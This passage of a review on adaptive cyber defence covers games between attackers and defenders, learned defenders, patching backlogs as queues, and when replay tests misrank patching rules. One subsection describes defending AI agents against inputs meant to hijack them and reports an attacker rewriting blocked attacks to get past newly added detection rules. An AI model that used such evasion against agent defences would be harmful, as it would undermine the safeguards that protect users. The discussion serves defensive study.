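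Oakley and Oprea compared QFlip with Greedy, a strategy from the original FlipIt work that is given the opponent's distribution and chooses the move with the best immediate return. QFlip's payoff was 5% to 50% higher against periodic opponents and 15% higher against opponents with uniformly random gaps between moves. Greedy does badly against a periodic opponent because it stops moving permanently if the next stretch of control looks too short to make a move worthwhile. This happens with probability *k*/δ, or half the time in the main experiment, so the reported gain against periodic opponents looks low, if anything.

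The opponents in these tests never react to the program. Under QFlip's rules, a defender that did react could exploit it. If the defender shortens its interval from 50 ticks to 40 after the program has settled, the program still moves 51 ticks after the last update it detected, which is now 11 ticks after a newer one. It keeps control for 29 of every 40 ticks and earns 0.10 per tick, when moving directly after each update would earn 0.35. The program is slow to learn the new schedule because its table still lists early moves as failures and it has almost stopped experimenting.

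### Training against many opponents

A defender may have no time to learn a new attacker's habits during the attack. In *PoolFlip*, Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) therefore train a defender in advance against a population of attackers. Their version of FlipIt lasts 100 steps. Control is worth 1 per step, a move costs 2, and a player can check who has control without moving, at a cost of 1. For a defender, a check might be a host scan or a review of the logs.

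The training attackers include one that strikes every four steps, one that strikes in bursts, one that grows more likely to strike the longer it has waited, and two that check at intervals and strike when they have lost control. The training method, Flip-PSRO, works as follows:

1. Draw attackers at random from the pool and train the defender against them with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
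2. Measure how well the defender does against each attacker.
3. Turn the results into new probabilities that favour the attackers it finds hardest, and train again.

The most successful version counts a game as won if the defender has control for at least half of it, and uses the share of games won in step 3.

Cadet and colleagues compare it with specialists, each trained against a single attacker, and with iterated best response, which trains one defender against the five attackers in turn. The sequential defender overreacted to its last opponent. It scored 23.5 against that attacker, almost equal to the specialist's 23.7. Against the burst attacker, which it had met much earlier, it scored 9.2, while the specialist for that attacker scored 42.0.

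They then tested both defenders on seven new attackers, which were the old types with different timing. The last two columns group these attackers by whether their interval is a multiple of the training interval.

| Defender | Training attackers | New, interval a multiple | Other new attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 40.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Best simple rule | 13.8 | not tested | not tested |
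| Iterated best response | 23.2 | 35.0 | −13.4 |
| Flip-PSRO | 31.1 | 40.7 | 21.2 |

Over all seven new attackers, Flip-PSRO averaged 32.3 and iterated best response averaged 14.2, which is the basis for the claim that Flip-PSRO is twice as effective. Almost all of the advantage comes from three attackers, two that act every six steps and one with longer bursts. Flip-PSRO also does much worse against these three than against the rest, so it seems to have learned something specific to intervals of four as well as something about attackers in general.

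The factor of two also comes from one version of the method. When Cadet and colleagues raised the target for control from 50% to 70%, the defender kept control 81% of the time in training instead of 76%, but its average against the new attackers fell to 20.1.

Adding earlier versions of the defender to its pool of opponents made it perform worse against the original attackers. In these runs a check cost only 0.1, and the program soon found the obvious strategy of checking often and moving whenever it had lost control. Two copies of it reached a stalemate. The best simple rule also depended on the cost of a check. Rules that relied on checking did poorly when a check cost half as much as a move, but checking at every step was best when it cost a twentieth as much. Reliable, low-cost checks therefore favour emergency updates, while high-cost checks favour moving without checking first.

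### A learning attacker against patches and resets

In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) instead had the attacker learn. They used a network of 12 machines in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of attacks that spread through a company network. The attacker learned over 20 episodes of 1,500 steps, using deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. In one run, nobody interfered. In another, a defender kept restoring machines that the attacker had taken, each with probability 0.3. In a third, a defender twice disabled the method the attacker was then relying on most.

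The main measure is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the attacker expected from an action and its new estimate of that value. Suppose it expected 10, received 2, and expects 5 from the steps that follow. With future rewards counted at 95%, the new estimate is 2 + 0.95 × 5 = 6.75, and the error is 6.75 − 10 = −3.25. The average size of these errors is large while the attacker is learning and shrinks as its predictions improve.

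| Defence | Average prediction error | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | early peak of 0.013, then 0.001 to 0.003 | levels off at about 470 |
| Two patches | about seven times higher at the first patch, less at the second, soon normal again | close to 470, with brief dips |
| Random resets | 0.003 to 0.006 throughout | 60–70% of the level with no defence |

After each patch, the attacker found another way in. It recovered faster from the second patch, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the alternatives it had already explored after the first. The resets kept it from ever holding a stable position. This is consistent with the argument for combining prompt patches with clean-ups at random times.

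The prediction error is weaker evidence than it looks, because random resets would keep it high even for an attacker with nothing left to learn. If a machine is worth 10 and a reset takes it away 30% of the time, the correct estimate is 7. The attacker is then wrong by 3 when it keeps the machine and by 7 when it loses it, for an average error of 4.2. The fall in reward is better evidence that the resets hurt the attacker. But the experiment doesn't account for the disruption resets cause, and restoring machines continually would disrupt a real company far more than two patches would. Two patches are also too few to show whether an attacker could keep up with a defender who patched its favourite route every week.

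### Retraining detectors

Defenders have to update the programs that detect attacks as well as those that predict which flaws attackers will exploit. *Fixed Points in Cyber Space* (Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues, 2021) studied detectors that use statistics about each network connection, rather than its content, to label it as harmless or part of a botnet. The data came from Locked Shields, a large annual cyber defence exercise.

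In one experiment, an attacking program learned to alter its traffic until the detector missed it. After the detector was retrained once on the altered traffic, the same method largely failed. Retraining would end the contest if attackers could make only small changes, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that real attackers can change their traffic almost at will and with little effort, so the attacker would move on to a larger change and the retrained detector would face the same problem again.

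Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained an attacker and a detector together to see what happens when both sides keep learning. The detector started out skilled, but the attacker soon learned to fool it reliably. Then the attacker's success suddenly collapsed. The detector recovered for a while, then fell to a score of about 0.4, where 1 means labelling every connection correctly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues can't explain why it settled there, but suspect that the way they initialised the detector made it unstable. The run shows that joint training can produce abrupt reversals, but a single run with an unexplained ending is weak evidence of where such contests usually lead.

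The exercise data show that a detector can quickly go out of date. A detector trained on traffic from 2018 raised false alarms on 0.8% of harmless connections from that year and 5% of those from 2017. If one connection in 1,000 is malicious, that is about 50 false alarms for each real attack instead of 8. The data don't show how much of the increase is due to attackers adapting, because the harmless traffic had changed too.

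Neural networks tend to forget patterns that are absent from recent training data, so an attack that has been out of use for a long time may work again after the detector is retrained. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest keeping a small store of typical old examples and including them in every retraining. In Barth and colleagues' terms, a detector retrained without these examples has overreacted to the latest attacks.

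They also speculate that the contest could end with defenders blocking all traffic except a few narrow, constantly changing patterns. That would leave attackers little room, but it would also make it hard for staff to use the network in any new way.

A retrained defender also has to cope with attackers who acquire abilities that didn't exist when it was trained. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, tested this on a standard simulated network of 13 machines, in which the attacker tries to disrupt a critical server. They started with KEEP, a leading defender that had learned to stop the benchmark's two scripted attackers completely. They then gave the attacker the new abilities to flood a machine with traffic and to break in using a method that the defender notices 10% of the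 time instead of 95%.

Nobody knew how best to use the new abilities, so an attacker first learned how by playing against KEEP. It earned a reward for each stage of an attack it completed and for the final disruption. Its success is the share of time steps in which it disrupted the server.

| Attacker's new abilities | Success against original KEEP | Success after KEEP retrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
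| Flooding | 0.43 | 0 |
| Stealthier break-in | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0 |

Retraining included the two scripted attackers as well as the learned one, and KEEP lost little of its skill against the scripted ones. With both new abilities in play, its average penalty against the more direct scripted attacker rose from 14.9 to 21.2, while its penalty against the learned attacker fell from 894 to 40. Potteiger and colleagues didn't let the attacker learn again against the retrained KEEP, so the last column shows that the defender can catch up with a known attacker, but not that it would stay ahead of one that kept learning.

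### What a trained policy proves

When each side trains only against the other's latest strategy, the two can get stuck in a cycle. In the small patching game, the attacker holds back when the defender patches, the defender then waits, the attacker strikes and the defender patches again. If this cycle continues indefinitely, the defender loses 3.5 per round on average, compared with 2 in equilibrium, and the attacker gains 0.75 instead of 0. Each new policy would still do very well in a test against its training opponent, because every strategy in the cycle is a best response to the one before it. Threshold Fictitious Self-Play guards against such cycles by training against the mixture of all earlier strategies.

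A more demanding test is to freeze the defender and train a fresh attacker against it. Potteiger and colleagues did this with the defender that had won the competition based on their simulated network and had completely stopped both scripted attackers. A learned attacker with no new abilities disrupted the server 66% of the time. The defender was vulnerable because it had trained against two opponents and had learned to beat only those two.

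How much the test reveals depends on the attacker. When Potteiger and colleagues trained an attacker on the benchmark's own rewards, without credit for intermediate stages, it disrupted the same server only 3% of the time. Someone who had run only that version would have concluded that the defender was sound. A learned attack that fails may only mean that the attacker trained badly, so these tests can prove that a weakness exists but not that there is none. Potteiger and colleagues also chose which stages to reward, so an attacker with a different plan might do better still.

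Simulated opponents are one of several differences between training and practice. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, report on a workshop of 25 specialists and divide these differences into two gaps. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, including its users and attackers, and the real one. The modelling gap comes from how designers translate the defender's job into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. A simplified simulator may have quirks, absent from a real network, that the defending program learns to exploit. If the simulator has no ordinary users, the program may learn a defence that would also shut out real ones.

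The length of the time step alone can change what a program learns. Hicks and colleagues give typical rewards of −2 for a compromised machine and −1 for restoring one. With two-minute steps, an hour-long intrusion adds up to −60. If the designers shorten the step to one minute and keep the same rewards, the total becomes −120, while a restoration is still −1. The program would then restore machines on weaker evidence, although the network and the attacker had not changed.

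Published work often leaves such problems unsolved. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security and looked for 11 common faults. Every paper had at least two, in whole or in part, and the average was 5.8. The most common fault concerned whether the learned policy had converged, and it appeared in 71% of the papers. About a third modelled the security problem wrongly to some degree, which can give a high score to a useless policy, such as one that protects a network by locking every account. The review excludes systems in which several programs learn at once, so it doesn't cover the joint training of attackers and defenders, where the opponent's changes make convergence harder to establish.

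## Whether repairing observed attacks can catch up

In Barth and colleagues' model, a defender that reacts to attacks can move its whole budget at once and does almost as well as the best fixed plan. A patching team has less freedom because each flaw takes time to repair, more reports arrive in the meantime, and a repair can fail or undo an earlier one. The team may eventually catch up, or its backlog may keep growing even when it works at full capacity.

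### The backlog as a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can describe this contest. Flaws join the queue when someone reports them and leave when the team patches them. The flaws still in the queue are the attack surface, the openings an attacker could use. In the simplest version, an average of λ flaws arrive per week at random. The team works on one flaw at a time and can patch an average of μ per week, with exponentially distributed repair times.

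In the long run, the backlog must rise from *n* flaws to *n* + 1 as often as it falls from *n* + 1 to *n*. If P(*n*) is the share of time with *n* flaws open, then λP(*n*) = μP(*n* + 1). Each share is λ/μ times the one before, which gives

mean backlog = λ / (μ − λ)

A team that can make 5 patches a week and receives 4 flaws a week has a mean backlog of 4 flaws. If arrivals rise to 4.8 a week, the mean backlog rises to 24. By Little's law, the average time a flaw stays open is the mean backlog divided by the arrival rate, so it rises from one week to five.

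The team needs spare capacity because it can't use a quiet week to patch flaws that nobody has reported yet. At 4.8 arrivals a week, one more patch a week would bring the mean backlog back down to 4. At 5 or more arrivals, the backlog never levels off. At 8, it grows by about 3 a week, or 156 in a year. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that disclosures of flaws in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. A team whose workload doubled would fall behind unless it had been idle more than half the time.

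Emergency patching changes the order of the queue but not its average length, because moving one flaw ahead delays the others. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) examines 1,672 resolved issues in Apache software and finds backlogs consistent with Little's law. The mean repair time was 10.7 times the median, so a minority of issues stayed open far longer than the rest.

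### Bursts and long delays

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general queue. A flaw leaves this queue when the defender patches it or an attacker first exploits it. The paper fits the model to ARVO, a dataset of 4,410 flaws that Google's automated testing found in 260 open-source projects between December 2016 and May 2024.

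Discoveries came in bursts, repairs lagged behind, and very long repairs were much more common than under an exponential distribution. Yun and colleagues divided the record into ten periods and fitted each separately. The simulated backlogs matched the real ones almost as closely as backlogs simulated by resampling the data directly. The fitted patching capacity, however, varied ninefold between periods, so the model describes the past well but does not predict the next period.

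Long repairs also keep the size of the backlog correlated over long periods. In a version of the model with unlimited staff, the backlogs at two dates are related only through flaws that stay open from one date to the other. Suppose the share of flaws still open after *s* weeks is proportional to *s*^(−1.5), which is within the range Yun and colleagues estimate. The covariance between the two backlogs is then inversely proportional to the square root of the time between the dates, so quadrupling that time only halves the covariance. A team that judges its exposure from one quiet quarter may be badly wrong. Yun and colleagues recommend regular cycles of discovery and patching to limit the longest delays.

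### Letting a program set the patching rate

Yun and colleagues also designed a program that learns how fast to patch. At each step, it receives the number of open flaws and chooses a patching rate within a fixed budget. It incurs penalties for open flaws, for patching effort, and for changing the rate, with the last penalty proportional to the size of the change.

The program uses a form of Q-learning with two tables. It updates the first after every step, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It chooses actions using the second, which it refreshes from the first at longer and longer intervals. Its policy therefore changes often at first and rarely later. This keeps switching costs low, but it could make the program slow to relearn when conditions change, as they did repeatedly in the ARVO data.

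Yun and colleagues prove that the program's total excess cost, compared with the best policy, grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes halves the average excess per episode. The guarantee holds only after on the order of *H*⁶ episodes or more, where *H* is the number of steps in an episode. They used ten steps, which makes *H*⁶ a million, but their test on the ARVO data had 64,395 episodes.

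| Test | Measure | Baseline | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arrivals | Successful exploits | Fixed patching rate | Up to 55% fewer |
| ARVO, at most 1 patch per six minutes | Mean backlog | 219.9 | 13.0 |
| ARVO, same total effort | Mean backlog | 267.5 | 146.6 |
| ARVO, same total effort | Backlog exceeded 5% of the time | 772 | 379 |

The claim that the program cuts the backlog by over 90% without a larger budget is based on the second row. Yun and colleagues matched the program's total number of patches to the real total, but this doesn't limit its speed, because each flaw needs one patch whether the team makes it in an hour or a year. The program could make up to 240 patches a day, while about 1.6 flaws arrived a day, so its advantage comes largely from a speed that the real developers didn't have.

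The third row is a fairer comparison and shows a 45% reduction. Even there, the program could save effort in a quiet year for a busy one, which a team of salaried staff can't do. The ARVO data also contain no attacks, so these tests measure exposure rather than break-ins.

### A surge or a permanent rise

Better tools for finding flaws can overload a team temporarily or permanently. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) separates old, undiscovered flaws from the new ones that programmers keep introducing. Suppose a team can patch 5 flaws a week and receives 3 new ones a week. A new tool then uncovers 260 old flaws over a year, or 5 more a week. The backlog grows to 156 by the end of the year and takes another 78 weeks to clear. If programmers introduced 5.5 flaws a week, the backlog would never clear, even after the tool had found all the old flaws.

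Linux data don't yet show which case applies. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, found that by the third quarter of 2026, code more than six months old was receiving fixes at about three times its historical rate. The increase was larger for older code, and the rate had not yet peaked for any age group. Exponential growth, steady growth and a curve that levels off fit the data equally well.

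The kernel's capacity grew too. First-time contributors wrote 3,149 fixes to this older code in the third quarter, up from 258 in the last quarter of 2025. But the share of such fixes with a recorded test fell from 12% to 7% in a year.

Yun and colleagues also simulated what happens when AI speeds up discovery, exploitation and patching by the same factor of four. The distribution of the backlog and the share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed the same, but successful exploits per unit of time rose from 2.06 to 8.24 because everything happened four times as fast. When patching didn't speed up, they rose to 13.23. These figures are somewhat too low for a steady state. Before the speedup, 5 flaws arrived per unit of time and the defender patched at most 2.5, so attackers would have had to exploit at least 2.5 to keep the backlog steady.

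In Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues' *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), attackers working on an open flaw attract others, so their number can grow exponentially. The average number of attacks per flaw is finite only if the growth rate is lower than both the rate at which the defender discovers a flaw and the team's spare capacity, μ − λ. In the simple queue, spare capacity is 1 flaw a week when 4 arrive each week and 0.2 when 4.8 arrive. If the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.5 a week, the average is finite in the first case, provided the defender discovers flaws fast enough. It is infinite in the second, because the chance that a flaw is still open falls more slowly than the number of attackers grows. Attackers are limited in number, so in practice an infinite average means that a few very old flaws would account for most of the attacks.

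### When repairs are sure to finish

The queue gives the average number of open flaws, but not whether a defender can ever close the last one. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study this question for AI systems, where an attack may be a prompt, a conversation or a document. They start with a fixed list of *N* attacks and make two assumptions about repairs:

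- **Effective repair:** the defender fixes every reported attack by the next round.
- **Retention:** later updates keep all earlier protection.

They also require that, in every round, the defender has at least some fixed chance ε of discovering each attack that still works, whatever has happened before.

Under these conditions, their main theorem states that, with probability 1, the defender will be protected against the whole list after a finite number of rounds. The chance that at least one attack still works after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*. Each attack goes unnoticed in a given round with probability at most 1 − ε, and once the defender notices it, it stays fixed. It therefore survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^*t*, and summing over all *N* attacks gives the bound.

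With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of discovering each one per round, the bound on the probability that any attack remains undiscovered falls below 5% after 986 rounds. That is about 19 years of weekly rounds, or less than three years of daily ones. Repairs that cover whole families of attacks greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. If testing samples one of the 1,000 attacks at random each round and each repair fixes only that attack, repairing them all takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks form ten equal families and each repair covers a family, it takes about 29.

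The discovery condition is hard to meet because the defender can't observe an exploit that an attacker is saving, and has to find it through testing. If the list keeps growing, as it does when an AI system accepts longer inputs, each attack is eventually covered, but there may never be a time when all of them are. The theorem also excludes the harm an attack does before the defender notices it.

Majumdar and Chavan examine that harm in a Stackelberg game. The defender first chooses how fast it finds flaws and how fast it repairs a break-in, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker gives up once the product of the defender's two rates reaches a threshold θ, which rises with the value of a break-in and falls with the cost of searching. Below the threshold, the chance of a break-in is

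1 − √(discovery rate × repair rate / θ)

With θ = 4 and the discovery and repair rates both at 1, the chance of a break-in at each opportunity is 50%. Doubling either rate lowers it to 29%. Doubling the repair rate also halves the length of each break-in. The attacker then has access for an average of 0.15 units of time per opportunity, compared with 0.29 when only the discovery rate doubles. Doubling both rates deters the attacker completely.

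### When one patch breaks another

Suppose a system has two flaws, A and B, and the patch for each removes the protection against the other. The defender patches A. Someone then reports B, and the patch for B reopens A. When someone reports A again, the defender patches it and reopens B. Effective repair holds as long as reports come one at a time, because each patch fixes the flaw just reported. Retention fails at every patch after the first, and the defender is never protected against both flaws. If someone reports A and B in the same round, effective repair fails as well, because no available update fixes both.

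Occasional failures are less serious. Suppose each repair leads to an average of *R* further repairs. If *R* is below 1, the repairs eventually stop, and each original flaw requires an average of 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*) repairs in total. Otherwise, the repairs may continue indefinitely.

Beale measured this ratio for about 71,000 Linux fixes made from 2018 to 2023. Each fix led to an average of 0.076 recorded follow-up fixes within two years, or 8% more work. These numbers don't separate incomplete repairs from repairs that cause new faults. An earlier study by Li and Paxson, which Beale cites, found that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% caused new faults.

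Even 8% matters to a team with little slack. With 4 new flaws a week, the follow-ups raise the mean backlog from 4 to about 6.5. With 4.8 new flaws a week, total arrivals are about 5.2 a week, more than the team can patch, so the backlog grows without limit. Beale estimates that if the tripled rate of fixing older code lasted and the stock of flaws didn't run down, the ratio over five years would rise from 0.09 to 0.17. The total demand for repairs would be about two and a half times its historical level.

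A repair that doesn't work does less damage than one that reopens an old flaw. If only half of all repairs succeed and the failures do no harm, the bound in the theorem takes about twice as long to fall to the same level, 1,976 rounds instead of 986. The same failure rate appears in the title of a podcast episode by Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, about a study of AI-written patches that Hoodlet co-authored.

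Majumdar and Chavan suggest protecting earlier repairs by testing each update against every recorded attack and against harmless inputs that it must not block. In the example, the patch for B would fail the test for A, and the team would have to find an update that fixes both. The tests cover only recorded cases, so an update could still reopen the system to a variant that nobody had recorded.

### Updating the defences of AI agents

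Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, tested a system that repairs its own defences. It screens what an AI agent reads for content meant to hijack it. When an attack gets through, a language model writes a new detection rule, and the system adopts the rule only if it catches enough known attacks without blocking too many harmless inputs. Four new rules reduced the success rate of unfamiliar attacks on three agents from 77–80% to about 39%.

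Liang and colleagues then let an attacker read the new rules and gave it five attempts to rewrite each of 113 attacks the system had blocked. Fifty couldn't be changed enough to avoid the rules. Of the other 63, the attacker got 38 past the defence. One further update caught all 38, but the share of harmless inputs blocked rose from 0.4% to 2.0%.

If one input in 1,000 is an attack, that increase raises the number of false alarms per real attack from about 4 to about 20. The attacker had no chance to respond to the last update, as in Potteiger and colleagues' test of a retrained defender.

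A separate test of CAITLYN supported the assumption of retention but mostly not the assumption of effective repair. Nine families of attack arrived one after another, and the system could write new rules after each. Detection of earlier families didn't decline. However, the system produced only four usable rules, and detection of attacks kept out of the rule-writing process rose from 16% to 30%. False alarms stayed at 1.6%.

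### Writing patches and installing them

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses a model of the race between patches and exploits to compare two ways of patching faster, writing patches sooner and installing them sooner. In the model, the share of systems that attackers can exploit on any day is the share still unpatched multiplied by the chance that a working exploit exists. The delays come from earlier studies, in which half of systems install a patch within about 100 days of its release, while many patches appear within weeks of disclosure.

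With these delays, the exploitable share peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year. The other rows of the table apply Lohn and Jackson's formulas to faster writing and faster installation.

| Change | Peak exploitable share | Day of peak | Share after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 55 | 8.5% |
| Patch ready on the day of disclosure | 36% | 45 | 6.3% |
| Installation five times faster | 28% | about 18 | 0.4% |

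Removing the delay in writing patches helps less than shortening the delay in installing them. The table also overstates the benefit of faster writing, because it covers only the 22% of patches that came out after the flaw was public, and the rest were ready by the time of disclosure.

Writing the fix may not be the slow step, even for newly reported flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, writes that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, take hours to days to assess each report but can usually fix a confirmed flaw quickly.

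The most outdated part of the 2022 model is the time attackers need to write an exploit. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker with hundreds of AI agents first broke into a real system in under four hours. If exploits were available immediately, about 90% of systems in the model would still be exploitable 30 days after disclosure, or about 62% if patches were installed five times faster.

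*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) therefore advises organisations to measure how long a critical patch takes to reach all their machines and work towards a target time. It also warns that careless installation can cause downtime. Hendrix and Faler list outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration in November 2026, which suggest that hurried patching is already breaking systems.

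## Comparing patching rules when attackers respond to them

A team that can't install every patch promptly needs a rule for which ones go first. Teams usually compare rules by replaying them on past attacks. The team takes a record of which flaws attackers exploited and when, works out which machines each rule would have patched by then, and picks the rule that would have left the fewest machines open. A careful replay gives each rule only the information available on the day of each decision.

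Even a careful replay assumes that attackers would have built the same exploits under the new rule. As with the choice of an update interval, that is reasonable when one firm changes its rule but not when most firms do. If most firms change, flaws at the back of the new queue stay open longer, so exploits for them earn more, while exploits for flaws at the front earn less. The economist Robert Lucas made the same objection to predicting a new policy's effects from how people behaved under the old one. In *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, Jiang, Oo and colleagues use a simulated game to find out when this matters.

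### Eight flaws and a limited budget

The game lasts eight periods and has eight flaws, which become public at random times during the first four periods. Each flaw affects between 20 and 100 machines. Once an attacker has an exploit, the defenders lose a fixed amount per period for every machine still vulnerable to it. This amount, the flaw's loss weight, is four times as high if the machines can be reached from the internet and twice as high if attackers can automate the exploit.

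In each period, routine repair closes every published flaw on 5% of the machines still open to it. The defenders also have a budget that would cover 5% of all the repairs needed at the start, and their rule decides how to spend it. They can use two signals:

- **The list** is modelled on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps. A flaw appears on it two periods after the attacker finishes the exploit, and about a fifth of flaws never appear.
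- **The score** is an estimate of the loss weight, available as soon as the flaw is public. In the main tests, it puts two flaws of different weights in the right order 70% of the time.

Under an evidence-first rule, defenders spend the budget on listed flaws, repairing the same fraction of each, and spend anything left over in order of score. Under a score-first rule, they ignore the list and spend the whole budget in order of score. Under the status quo, they reserve 80% of the budget for listed flaws and spend the rest in order of score.

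The attacker sees the patching rule and decides which exploits to build. It gains whatever the defenders lose and pays a one-off cost for each exploit. It usually picks a profitable combination of exploits but sometimes makes mistakes. The replay tests both rules against the exploits that the attacker would build against the status quo, while the other evaluation tests each rule against the attacker's response to that rule.

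### How a rule can make an exploit worth building

Jiang and colleagues work through a case with two flaws and an attacker who makes no mistakes. Flaw A has a loss weight of 2 and affects 40 machines, while flaw B has a weight of 1 and affects 100. Flaw A never appears on the list, although defenders can still repair it. The table gives the defenders' total loss, which is also the attacker's gain before costs.

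| Exploits built | Status quo | Evidence-first | Score-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 229 | 229 | 229 |
| B only | 595 | 575 | 651 |
| Both | 935 | 955 | 879 |

Suppose each exploit costs 360. Under the status quo, building A as well as B would gain the attacker only about 340 more, so the attacker builds only B. The replay therefore compares 575 with 651, and evidence-first comes out ahead.

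But under evidence-first, the defenders move their budget to B once it is on the list, which leaves A open for longer. Adding an exploit for A then brings the attacker 380, so the attacker builds both exploits and the defenders lose 955. Under score-first, the defenders repair A first, so adding an exploit for A brings only 229 and the attacker builds only the exploit for B. Score-first is better by 304, although it was 76 worse in the replay.

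The replay ranks the rules in the wrong order only if an exploit costs between about 341 and 380. If it cost 300, the attacker would build both exploits under the status quo, and the replay would correctly favour score-first. If it cost 400, the attacker would build only B under all three rules, and the replay would be exactly right.

When exploits cost nothing to develop, a replay never overstates the defenders' loss under a rule, because the attacker chooses the exploits that hurt them most under that rule. When exploits are costly, a replay can overstate the loss, but by no more than the attacker saves on development.

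### When the ranking reverses

The main test used 1,600 randomly generated sets of eight flaws. At a relative cost of 1, an attacker who made no mistakes would build exploits for roughly a tenth of the flaws under the status quo.

| Relative cost of an exploit | Better rule in the replay | Better rule when the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | Score-first, by 37 | Score-first, by 83 |
| 0.60 | Evidence-first, by 23 | Score-first, by 36 |
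| 1.00 | Evidence-first, by 47 | Evidence-first, by 82 |

In the middle row, evidence-first does better than score-first by 3.0% of the status-quo loss in the replay, but score-first does better by 4.7% once the attacker responds. Most of this change comes from the number of exploits, since the attacker builds 3.68 on average against evidence-first and 3.19 against score-first. The exploits that the attacker still builds against score-first are the more damaging ones, which cancels about half of the benefit of facing fewer exploits.

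Attackers may not know how many organisations follow a new rule. Jiang and colleagues therefore let every defender adopt the rule and vary the share that the attacker believes has adopted it. If the attacker believes that nobody has, it builds the same exploits as in the replay. At the middle cost, the better rule changes from evidence-first to score-first when the believed share reaches about 43% (95% interval 32% to 54%). At the low and high costs, the attacker's belief doesn't change which rule is better. Jiang and colleagues set this belief as an input and don't model how an attacker would form it.

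Reversals between these two rules appeared at only 3 of the 21 costs tested, all near the point where the rules do about equally well. The middle-cost reversal disappeared if the attacker could finish only one exploit per period. The reversals were larger with more flaws. With 32 flaws and a slightly higher cost, evidence-first looked 6.0% better in the replay, but score-first was actually 8.6% better. Jiang and colleagues also tested how much a defender gains by allowing for the attacker's response when choosing how to split the budget. With 30% of defenders adopting the chosen split, the gain was 0.72% of the status-quo loss, below the 2% they had set in advance as large enough to matter.

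Evidence-first also does badly because it treats all listed flaws alike, even though the defenders have scores for them. This problem has little to do with replay. Jiang and colleagues tried a combined rule that repairs listed flaws in order of score, then the rest the same way. On a fresh set of games at the middle cost, evidence-first was 42 points worse than score-first, while the combined rule was only 4 points worse, a difference that could be due to chance. At higher costs, the combined rule was better than score-first.

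The exploit costs and the quality of the scores are invented, not fitted to data. The experiments therefore show that a replay can lead to the wrong choice of rule, but not how often this happens in practice or which rule a particular organisation should use.

### Ranking flaws by predicted exploitation

Many organisations rank flaws by a forecast of whether attackers will exploit them. Jiang and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the exploits that the attacker builds under the status quo, then had the defenders spend their whole budget in order of predicted probability. At a relative cost of 0.71, this rule beat score-first by 2.6% of the status-quo loss in the replay, but was 11.9% worse when the attacker responded.

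The predictor became less accurate when defenders used it, because the attacker moved away from the flaws they now patched first. Its accuracy is the chance that it correctly orders two flaws with different probabilities of exploitation, so guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy was 0.653 when defenders ranked flaws by score and 0.568 when they ranked them by its predictions.

When Jiang and colleagues refitted the predictor to the latest round of attacks, the rule was 10% to 12% worse than score-first in even rounds and about equal in odd rounds. Each refit was based on where the attacker had gone last time, and the attacker then moved again. Training on all rounds together removed most of the swings, but after ten refits the rule was still about 2% worse than score-first, although a replay showed it about 5% better. Multiplying the predicted probability by the score worked better, with a gain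 of 1.1% over score-first even after the attacker responded.

Lower accuracy doesn't always mean worse protection. A rule that used the exact status-quo probabilities lost even more accuracy after deployment (0.170), yet it beat score-first by a wide margin. When a rule drives an attacker away from its best targets, the forecast becomes wrong but the defenders are safer. Tests of a predictor therefore need to measure losses under the rule that uses it, as well as accuracy.

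### Twelve years of real campaigns

Data on real attacks can fill some of the gaps left by invented costs. In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) studied advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that target particular organisations, often for long periods. They used more than 500 reports to build a database of 86 groups and about 350 campaigns from 2008 to 2020.

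More than half of the campaigns exploited no software flaw and relied on methods such as deceptive emails, so patching could not have stopped them. Of the 162 that did use a flaw, 119 used only flaws that were already public. Much more skilled groups therefore often rely on known flaws, much as work-averse mass attackers reuse old exploits.

Di Tizio and colleagues then asked how an organisation would have fared under four update strategies:

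- **Immediate:** install every new version when it comes out.
- **Planned:** install every new version after a fixed delay.
- **Reactive:** update only when someone publishes a flaw in the installed version, after the same delay.
- **Informed reactive:** do the same, but start when a flaw receives a CVE number, which can happen before the public learns of it. This represents a firm that pays for early information.

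They applied the strategies to Office, Acrobat Reader, Flash Player, Air and the Java runtime on Windows. The dates were accurate only to the month, so each result is a range. The lower figure is the result if updates came before attacks in the same month, and the higher figure is the result if the attacks came first.

| Strategy | Delay | Updates, 2008–2020 | Chance of compromise if attacked | Odds relative to immediate |
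|---|---|---|---|---|
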